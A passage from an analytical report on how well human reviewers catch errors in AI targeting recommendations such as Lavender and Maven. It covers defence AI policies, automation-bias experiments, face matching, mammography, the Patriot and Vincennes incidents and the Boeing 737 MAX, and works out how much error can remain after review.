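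The directive is also a poor fit for software that only makes recommendations. It excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does include functions such as cueing potential targets to an operator, so it covers flags produced by a weapon's own software. A separate platform such as Maven, which passes targets to many different weapons, is harder to classify. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fall. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That view is sensible for anyone worried about wrong flags, because a reliable missile will still kill the wrong person if the target list is wrong.

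The directive also contains no error limit. It calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" without giving a level, and it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Such thresholds may exist but not be public. The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people whom commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". Read literally, this definition excludes the mistake that the review exists to catch, because if a reviewer approves a wrong flag and the missile hits the flagged man, the commander did intend to hit him.

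Two provisions are more useful to a reviewer. The Department of Defense requires weapon designs to use data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. This resembles the US test for medical software, which is whether a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation. The department also requires monitoring to identify when a change in the software or its surroundings calls for new testing. Both provisions would help reviewers of Lavender-style scores, but they apply only to weapon systems.

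The British, NATO and Australian wordings are broader than the American one. A 2026 article on AI targeting in The Cove, the Australian Army's online professional journal, compares the four.

| Policy | Key wording | Does it reach software that only recommends? | Limit on time, evidence or error in that wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Only as part of a weapon system | None |
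| UK Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" | Yes, it concerns defence AI in general | None |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Yes, they concern AI in defence | None |
| Australian defence AI policy (March 2026) | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | Yes, it concerns defence AI in general | None |
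| "Meaningful human control" | A phrase that many states want in a treaty | No, the treaty talks concern autonomous weapons | None |

"Meaningful human control" sounds stricter than "appropriate judgment", and its supporters intend it to be. According to The Cove, 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025, but Australia was not among them. British policy also uses the phrase, but qualifies it with "context-appropriate human involvement", which brings it close to the American position. A reviewer who approves a name after 20 seconds has control in the sense that he could have refused. Whether that control was meaningful depends on what he knew and what he could check, neither of which the phrase specifies.

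Armies can write firmer rules for evidence. Before the war, the Israeli military required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support each Lavender prediction, and an auditor could have checked compliance by counting them. Because this was an internal procedure, the army could cut the requirement to one piece when the war began without changing any law or published policy.

### What is changing

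On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new text appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should first check whether it is still in force.

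The memorandum gives few clues about what a new text would require of reviewers. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but gives no figure. It never uses the phrase "human judgment", and its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. The White House ordered standardised testing methods for national security AI within 120 days, for publication "where appropriate". If those methods require a figure for the share of flags that are false under each condition of use, they could matter more to a reviewer than any new definition of autonomy.

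The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human operator to be in the loop. It defines these weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it sets out how senior officials may approve them. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", which may describe American practice.

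Congress is trying to fill some of the gaps through the annual defence bill, which had not become law by 5 December 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version would extend the directive to AI that helps to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including target development. That would cover Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change". He said that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow.

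The Senate committee's version would be more useful to an auditor. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the bill would require supervision by human operators, a means of stopping the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a wrong flag that a reviewer caught in time counts as a near miss, the repository could help show how often review works. But the bill would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds. The bill also repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS found no detail in it about what that judgment would involve.

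International talks are moving more slowly and mostly concern autonomous weapons rather than systems that identify targets for human review. On 21 November 2026, a Geneva conference of the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to the legal news site Jurist, the convention works by consensus, and opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The states instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia maintains that existing law is enough. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted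 the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

A binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not restrict targeting software. The UN guidance that Jurist cites defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Lavender and Maven, as their users describe them, fall outside that definition because a person approves each target. An army could comply with a treaty that used this definition even if its reviewers spent only 20 seconds on each name.

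### Five procedures from Australia

An article in The Cove offers a more practical response. It begins with an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied intelligence cell that the commander has never met built the target file over sixteen hours. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, and no Australian procedure covers the situation. The commander has to ask over the radio whether to apply the ally's standard or Australia's.

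The article proposes five draft procedures that units could adapt and try out before their next exercise:

1. The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and a note on where the data came from. The commander acknowledges each item by name before authorising a strike.
2. The unit tags a recommendation if the origin of the training data is unknown, an ally supplied it, or someone recently updated the model. The tag does not stop the strike, but it changes the paperwork and the trigger for a later review.
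3. A second authority must approve a strike above a set threshold, such as a level of expected civilian harm, or when the recommendation comes from an ally.
4. The legal officer runs through five questions with the commander. They cover the evidence that the target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians, the origin of the data, and whether Australian rules allow the strike. The last is what the officer would ask with ten more seconds.
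5. After an AI-derived strike, the unit records the model, its confidence, the verification evidence and any tag on the training data. Formation staff combine these records and use them to improve doctrine.

The legal officer's questions are the most likely to catch a wrong flag, because the first is whether the unit can identify the target as lawful from verification "independent of the AI". Listening for a man's voice would not be enough. But five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each, so the officer can answer the first properly only if somebody gathered the independent evidence before the recommendation reached the commander.

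The other procedures do less to stop a mistake. Reading out a score of 0.94 ensures that everyone hears the same number, but it may also make an unchecked number more persuasive. Tagging a doubtful recommendation without delaying the strike leaves the doubt unresolved. The second approver could help, much as the EU requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications. But the suggested triggers are expected civilian harm and an ally's involvement, so a man alone on an empty road whom the unit's own software has misidentified would get only one reviewer.

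The Cove article argues that an army needs a set procedure whether its reviewers have 20 seconds or 200 and whether the error rate is 10% or 1%. That is true, but those numbers should determine what the procedure contains. The article leaves the thresholds and the permitted delay to each unit. This makes sense for a draft, but two units could adopt the same five procedures and run very different reviews.

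The article also suggests that Australia repeat its legal review of targeting software whenever the model is updated, retrained or replaced. Article 36 of the protocol requires a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but lawyers are still debating whether a software update to a decision-support system requires a new review. Each repeat review would also be a good time to measure the error rate again.

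The strike records could help with that measurement, but the proposed list leaves out whether the flag turned out to be correct. If units recorded that, they could begin to calculate how many of the flags they approved were wrong. This would be slow because a strike often destroys the evidence.

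## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Two figures describe how well a reviewer does the job. The catch rate is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct flags that the reviewer rejects. Armies have not published either figure for their targeting staff. The evidence comes from experiments, civilian jobs that involve similar checking, and a few closely investigated accidents.

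Reviewers can make two opposite errors. Automation bias, or relying too heavily on the machine, lowers the catch rate. Algorithm aversion, or rejecting the machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, raises the false rejection rate. Reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the other, and if a review process is designed only to counter automation bias, staff can reject correct flags and still miss incorrect ones.

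### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues is the closest thing to a public test of targeting staff. In May 2025, 236 cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They had 7 or 10 seconds to compare the wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape with a guide. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

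The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) had already reported. The main results cover the easier rounds in which the AI gave the advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
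| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds in the first row, including those in which the advice was right and there was no mistake to catch, so they are less reassuring than they look. The third row is closer to what a reviewer needs because it comes from a statistical model restricted to wrong advice. Its 95% intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

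Even these rates probably understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer. If a participant's first answer was already wrong, the wrong advice matched it and gave no reason to switch. In untimed practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If their first answers in the main test were about as accurate, cadets who started with a right answer gave it up after wrong advice roughly one time in nine, and civilians roughly one time in three.

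The civilians' practice score also makes the comparison less favorable to the cadets. There were only two possible answers, so the civilians' 52% was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a clear difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice is much less informative. Only about half the rounds included correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject almost nine in ten correct recommendations to reach 44% of all rounds, which is hard to believe of people who mostly knew the answer. The count almost certainly includes rounds in which a participant was right from the start, saw that the advice agreed and kept their answer. The researchers concede that their measure can't separate distrust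 of the algorithm from participants' confidence in their own first answers. The experiment is therefore decent evidence about automation bias but very weak evidence about algorithm aversion.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They volunteered (45% of those invited took part), knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suspect military training helped but say they can't prove it.

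For targeting, the more serious limit is that the analysis of automation bias covers only rounds in which participants could check the advice by eye. It leaves out the harder rounds because the researchers had completely hidden one of the three features, so nobody could verify the advice. Those rounds most resemble checking a Lavender score. The 8.3% figure applies to someone who can look inside the yellow box. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer normally sees the flag first.

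The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the "extensively tested" source was no more accurate than the other. The cadets couldn't have known that, and they behaved sensibly. Reviewers will probably also believe the error rate in their briefing, even when it is wrong.

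### Telling people how reliable the aid is

A group of Canadian experiments tested the effect of a true briefing. Bryant (2009) summarises them for Canada's defence research agency in *Combat Identification (15au)*. The aid was a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query to a target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes back, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder, so the soldier has to decide how strongly "unknown" suggests an enemy.

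In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands put 24 people through a simulated version of this task. They varied how reliable the aid was and told half of the participants how reliable it was. They measured sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell enemies from friends, and response bias, which is how ready the person is to shoot when unsure. Ordinary accuracy scores mix the two. An experimenter who knows how often an "unknown" is really an enemy and how serious each kind of mistake is can calculate the best response bias and see how far each participant is from it.

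Participants who knew the aid's true reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as the aid got better or worse. Those who had to estimate its reliability themselves found this difficult, so some could rely too much on a poor aid that they believed was good, or neglect a good one.

This is the most direct evidence that a known error rate is worth telling the reviewer, though the benefit is fairly small. A better response bias makes reviewers more cautious with an unreliable aid but does not help them see which target is the friend.

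How the screen shows the aid's reliability can also matter. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, tested displays that showed the aid's answer and its reliability either in one symbol or separately. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were together. They also told friend from enemy better with a mesh pattern that broke up as reliability fell than with a pie chart. In a follow-up with still images, the mesh had this advantage only at lower reliability levels. A confidence figure in a separate panel or an annex to the target file is probably easier to ignore.

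These studies were simulations. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler had twelve military police soldiers fire real rifles on a range while wearing goggles that dimmed their sight. The rifles carried an identification aid that was either always right or right 60% of the time. As expected, both the goggles and the aid's reliability affected the results. Twelve people are too few to establish much about the size of either effect, but the experiment suggests that the laboratory findings aren't just a product of sitting at a computer.

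### When an aid stops helping

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* and found that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even if they would do better by ignoring it. They depend on it most when they have other work to do, as an analyst with several hundred names to review does.

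Maven's 60% score from 2024 is below the 70% line, but that doesn't show the software was worse than no aid at all. Reliability in these studies usually means the share of all the aid's judgments that are right, including the times it correctly flags nothing, and Maven's 60% may have measured something else. The 70% line is a general caution about poor aids, so it can't be used to decide whether a particular share of false flags is acceptable.

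People also get too little out of good aids. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people working with an aid that was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time and that also estimated its own certainty. The paper compared their results with mathematical models of how well two sources of information can be combined, from perfectly efficient to very wasteful. The participants came close to the most wasteful models and used the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other. This was mainly because they ignored good advice.

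The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Adding the AI tended to improve results when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to worsen them when the AI was better.

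This finding does not justify removing the reviewer from targeting. The experiments mostly measure overall accuracy, which counts a missed fighter and a dead bystander as equal mistakes. The law does not treat them as equal, and it requires verification even when the software is good. The finding does help in judging whether a review is worth the time. A reviewer adds something by knowing something the software does not or by judging the same evidence better. B., the officer who spent 20 seconds listening for a man's voice, could do neither for most of the errors on his list.

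### Rare errors are easier to miss

As the software improves, reviewers see fewer wrong flags, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report something.

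Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic over several months. Cancer remained rare in the workload as a whole, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added cases. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

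If those first figures carried over to targeting, a reviewer with 1,000 flags, 10% of them wrong, would let 16 of the 100 wrong flags through. If better software got only 1% wrong, the reviewer would miss 3 of the 10. The better software would still be safer, despite the lower catch rate. An army that tests its reviewers on a set in which half the flags are wrong will overestimate their catch rate in real work, where wrong flags are much rarer. The West Point experiment has this weakness too.

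Reviewers may do worse at targeting than these numbers suggest, because a wrong flag has no standard appearance, whereas a person looking for a gun in a suitcase knows what a gun looks like. Reviewers can also stop checking. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled experiments in which people could accept an alarm or look at further information first. As the share of correct alarms rose, people accepted more of them without looking further. The share of correct alarms is one minus the share of false flags, so this finding applies directly to a reviewer deciding whether to open the underlying intelligence.

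It is reasonable to check a better alarm less if the checker has other things to do and mistakes do little harm. In Schuler's experiments, participants looked for threats in images while keeping a moving target centred on another screen, and they knowingly gave up some detection accuracy to track the target better. A reviewer with a long queue faces the same trade-off, but someone else suffers the consequences of a mistake.

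Other work shows the same pattern. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. *Identifying Black Swans* (2009), on air traffic, cites ample evidence that people respond more slowly to unexpected events when those events are less likely. A reviewer who has just approved 60 good flags in a row will be slow to see what is wrong with the next one, and may miss the error if there are only 20 seconds to find it.

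### Faces and mammograms

Passport offices have done work similar to target review for years. Their software compares an applicant's photograph with millions of others, and an officer decides whether any of the suggested matches is the same person. Soldiers in Gaza made a similar comparison when they checked live photographs against the faces in Lavender's database.

Catching a machine's mistakes is harder than it looks. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared people in front of them with the photographs on their identity cards, and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. The officers did no better than students on a second task, and their accuracy was unrelated to their length of service or amount of training. Average accuracy was poor, although some officers did very well.

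Software makes the comparison harder still because it suggests lookalikes. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018) describes the Australian system, which searches the whole database and gives the officer the photographs that score highest for resemblance. Almost every wrong candidate therefore looks like the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports that people given such lists made errors on more than 50% of adult faces and more than 60% of children's faces. Passport officers who used the system every day were again no better than students.

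When a system flags people by resemblance, whether of faces or of anything else, the people it wrongly flags resemble real targets. If a police officer is flagged because their phone calls follow a fighter's pattern, a reviewer who checks the same calls will find them suspicious too. Testing reviewers on a random sample of the population would therefore overstate how well they can tell fighters from civilians on a list that software has already filtered.

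Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, note that people get up to 20% of face matches wrong even when the photographs are good and evenly lit. Time pressure makes them less accurate. Over a long session, they also become considerably worse at judging pairs that show two different people, which at a border means letting impostors through. In Fysh and Bindemann's own experiments, incorrect on-screen labels of whether the faces matched also reduced people's accuracy.

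The clearest measurement of how wrong suggestions affect experts comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk, with a supposed AI system suggesting a category for each. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

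| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the machine's suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy, so a manager who looked only at those cases would think the three groups were equally good. Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those cases right.

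The tests differ in too many ways to say firmly why trained doctors did so much worse than cadets with a few practice rounds. The radiologists chose among several categories and often had no clear way to prove the suggestion wrong, while the cadets had a guide containing the right answer. The radiologists also saw the suggestion before they had made up their own minds. In both respects, a reviewer looking at a scored name is more like the radiologists. The cadets' results apply better to reviewing a sharp image of a vehicle with a reference chart at hand.

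### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two military disasters show automation bias and its apparent opposite. In the first, during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado, which was flying home, had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming at them.

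The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation would be fatal. But in the Iraq war, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies.

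The base rate problem applies to aircraft as well as people. Suppose that all of those sorties had passed a Patriot battery and the software had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile. Its specificity would have been an excellent 99.99%, but it would still have produced about four false missile warnings alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of the warnings would have been wrong. Crews who had learned to trust the classification had no reason to expect such a high share of false warnings.

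In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) present case studies of Army and Navy air-defence incidents, Tesla's Autopilot, and accidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors, and they treat it as a problem for organisations as well as individuals to fix. The Patriot case supports this view. The army had taught the crews to do what they did, so it would be unfair to call them lazy or credulous.

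People can also make mistakes when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

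Kahn and colleagues, in the West Point paper, give the Vincennes as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. They write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected this. Their account is a little too simple. Aegis had the right altitude and transponder data, but the crew still had to interpret them to identify the aircraft. The US Navy's investigation put much of the blame on stress and on crew members unconsciously distorting what they saw to fit the attack they expected. The crew seem to have misread the data rather than distrusted the system.

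One experiment in Bryant's summary reproduced a mild form of this. Researchers sent 28 Canadian reservists on patrol through a simulated village and sometimes warned them beforehand of a general threat. After a warning, they reported more enemies but were no better at recognising real ones. They also wrongly identified slightly more friendly or neutral people as hostile, though this effect was only marginally significant.

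Preventing the two disasters would have required different kinds of review. The Patriot crews needed evidence from a source other than the classification on their screen. The crew of the Vincennes already had contrary evidence but needed someone calm enough to read it correctly. A general instruction to be more sceptical of the computer might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner.

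### What training, disclosure and practice change

Teaching reviewers a little about AI may not help. In their nine-country experiment, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least AI background leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion, while automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. If that pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to machine learning could make a reviewer more trusting. The West Point cadets knew much more about AI than the civilians and did better, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for the difference between the groups.

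Longer training doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received advice from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those whose advice had no added errors. This result is better evidence of a course's value than a record of attendance, though it may date quickly as doctors get used to these tools.

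Training in the task itself has a stronger record. In their 2015 study, White and colleagues also tested specialist facial examiners, who learn to compare faces feature by feature and work under experienced colleagues. The examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both the passport officers and the students. The passport officers had gained no such advantage from routine repetition, perhaps because they seldom find out when they have let a fraudulent application through. Choosing people with a natural talent for faces also helps, but when Balsdon and colleagues simulated selecting a specialist team with screening tests, accuracy improved only slightly.

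The Toronto experiments found that disclosing the error rate helps people set the right level of caution. Schuler found that participants who were told how likely the alarms were to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who were not. The difference was small because everyone learned after each trial whether the alarm had been correct, and most people moved towards a sensible strategy on their own. Targeting staff rarely get that feedback, so they probably depend more on being told the error rate than Schuler's participants did.

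Practice can also help people catch rare errors. In further experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of searching with common targets and immediate feedback. When people went back to images with few targets and no feedback, they missed fewer targets for a while. The equivalent for a reviewer would be a short run of old flags with known answers, including many wrong flags, before and during the shift. Nobody has published a test of this on military reviewers.

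How a reviewer handles each flag seems to matter most. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. An instruction to find out who was carrying the phone on the day of the suspicious calls gives the reviewer something to do, unlike an instruction to "stay alert to automation bias", provided that the reviewer has somewhere to look up the answer.

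## How much error may remain, and how much to rely on the reviewer

Before writing instructions for reviewers, an armed force has to decide how much remaining error to accept, meaning the share of approved flags that are wrong. The remaining error depends on the software's false flag share and on how often reviewers reject wrong flags and right ones. Any limit on it therefore requires a certain level of accuracy from reviewers, and some limits require more accuracy than people can achieve.

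### From catch rate to remaining error

Take the 1,000 flags a day of which 100 are wrong. If c is the catch rate and r is the false rejection rate, reviewers approve 100(1 − c) wrong flags and 900(1 − r) right ones, so:

remaining error = 100(1 − c) ÷ [100(1 − c) + 900(1 − r)]

Reviewers who catch 10% of the wrong flags and never reject a right one approve 990 flags, of which 90 are wrong. The remaining error is 9.1%, barely better than no review. If they catch half the wrong flags and reject 5% of the right ones, it is 5.5%. Tighter limits quickly become demanding, even if reviewers never reject a right flag:

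| Limit on remaining error | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 53% |
| 2% | 82% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

False rejections barely change these figures. With a false rejection rate of 20%, meeting a 1% limit requires a catch rate of 93% instead of 91%, though the army loses 180 real targets a day. But review lowers the error only if reviewers reject wrong flags more often than right ones. If they reject 20% of each, the remaining error is still 10%.

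The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did about that badly. The very experienced ones would have cut a 10% error rate to about 7%. The comparison is rough, because a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The West Point cadets, who could compare each aircraft with a chart, kept a right answer despite wrong advice about eight times in nine, which would leave an error rate of about 1.2%. A 1% limit may therefore be achievable for sharp images of vehicles, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it is for scored names.

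The limit should also include a daily count of wrong flags approved. At a remaining error of 5.5%, reviewers approve 50 wrong flags a day. If the software's output rises to 5,000 flags a day and all the rates stay the same, they approve 250, and a limit written only as a percentage would allow that increase.

### How aviation sets a limit

The American rule on aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration circular, describes one acceptable way to comply and gives figures for each class of failure.

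| Class | Effect on passengers and others outside the flight crew | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

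The figure of one in a billion came from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all system failures combined. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one per billion hours. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

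The method of dividing up a total can be applied to targeting, though these probabilities can't, because they are per hour of flight and targeting needs a rate per flag. Suppose an army decides that no more than 2% of its strikes may hit the wrong person or building, whatever the cause. If its records show that half of such mistakes come from bad coordinates or stray munitions, wrong flags can account for mistakes in at most 1% of strikes. Someone still has to choose and defend the 2% limit, and meeting it would not excuse anyone from verifying each target.

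Besides setting a numerical limit on risk, aviation requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The equivalent in targeting would be that one mistaken phone record must never be enough both to produce a flag and to satisfy the reviewer.

### What designers may assume about the crew

An aircraft manufacturer may count on the crew to contain a failure only after checking that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. The response can't require exceptional skill or strength, or overload the crew. If crews could not cope, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

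B.'s review of Lavender's names already fails the first check, because a man's voice gave him no warning that the flag was wrong.

The weakness in the aviation method is that once an action passes, the safety analysis may assume crews do it successfully, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often they make mistakes. For a reviewer, that would mean assuming a catch rate of 100%.

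### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on such an assumption for the 737 MAX. A new function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. Boeing recognised that MCAS could activate by mistake. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing classed this failure as "major" because it expected pilots to notice the movement and counter it. By the figures in the table above, a major failure is allowed to occur about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. It is also allowed to result from a single fault, and MCAS relied on a single sensor.

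The US House Transportation Committee found that Boeing expected pilots to respond within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. An international review found no studies supporting the guidance on reaction times. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should class the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise it quickly enough. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 mentioned the slow response, but the committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

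The simulator tests were also easier than the real emergencies. Boeing had moved the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, without simulating the faulty sensor that would activate MCAS. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, that sensor also triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

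A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including this one, had responded as Boeing assumed. A safety case has to cover crews who do not work out how to respond, so a manufacturer could not rely on one safe landing to show that pilots can handle the failure.

The NTSB made seven recommendations. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reassess their assumptions, to account for every alert that might accompany a failure, and to change designs, procedures or training where needed. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, write them into its rules, and require displays that make the most urgent action clear. In an NTSB press statement, chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions used to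 certify the aircraft and what the crews experienced.

The FAA has adopted part of this. Its 2024 circular, which accompanies the revised rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), follows an instruction from Congress to emphasise the documentation of failures and pilot response times. The circular still treats calculating crew error as infeasible.

An army could make the same mistake with its reviewers' catch rate. Suppose it allows at most 1% of approved flags to be wrong and assumes that reviewers catch 95% of wrong flags. It can then accept software that gets 17% of its flags wrong. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong flags, about 9% of the approved flags will be wrong. Testing reviewers on one clear case at a time in a quiet room could overstate their catch rate, just as testing pilots without the other alarms could overstate how well they respond.

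An army can measure how many wrong flags its reviewers catch, because they see wrong flags every day. Aircraft manufacturers lack this advantage, since a pilot may never meet a particular failure.

### When the machine's instruction comes first

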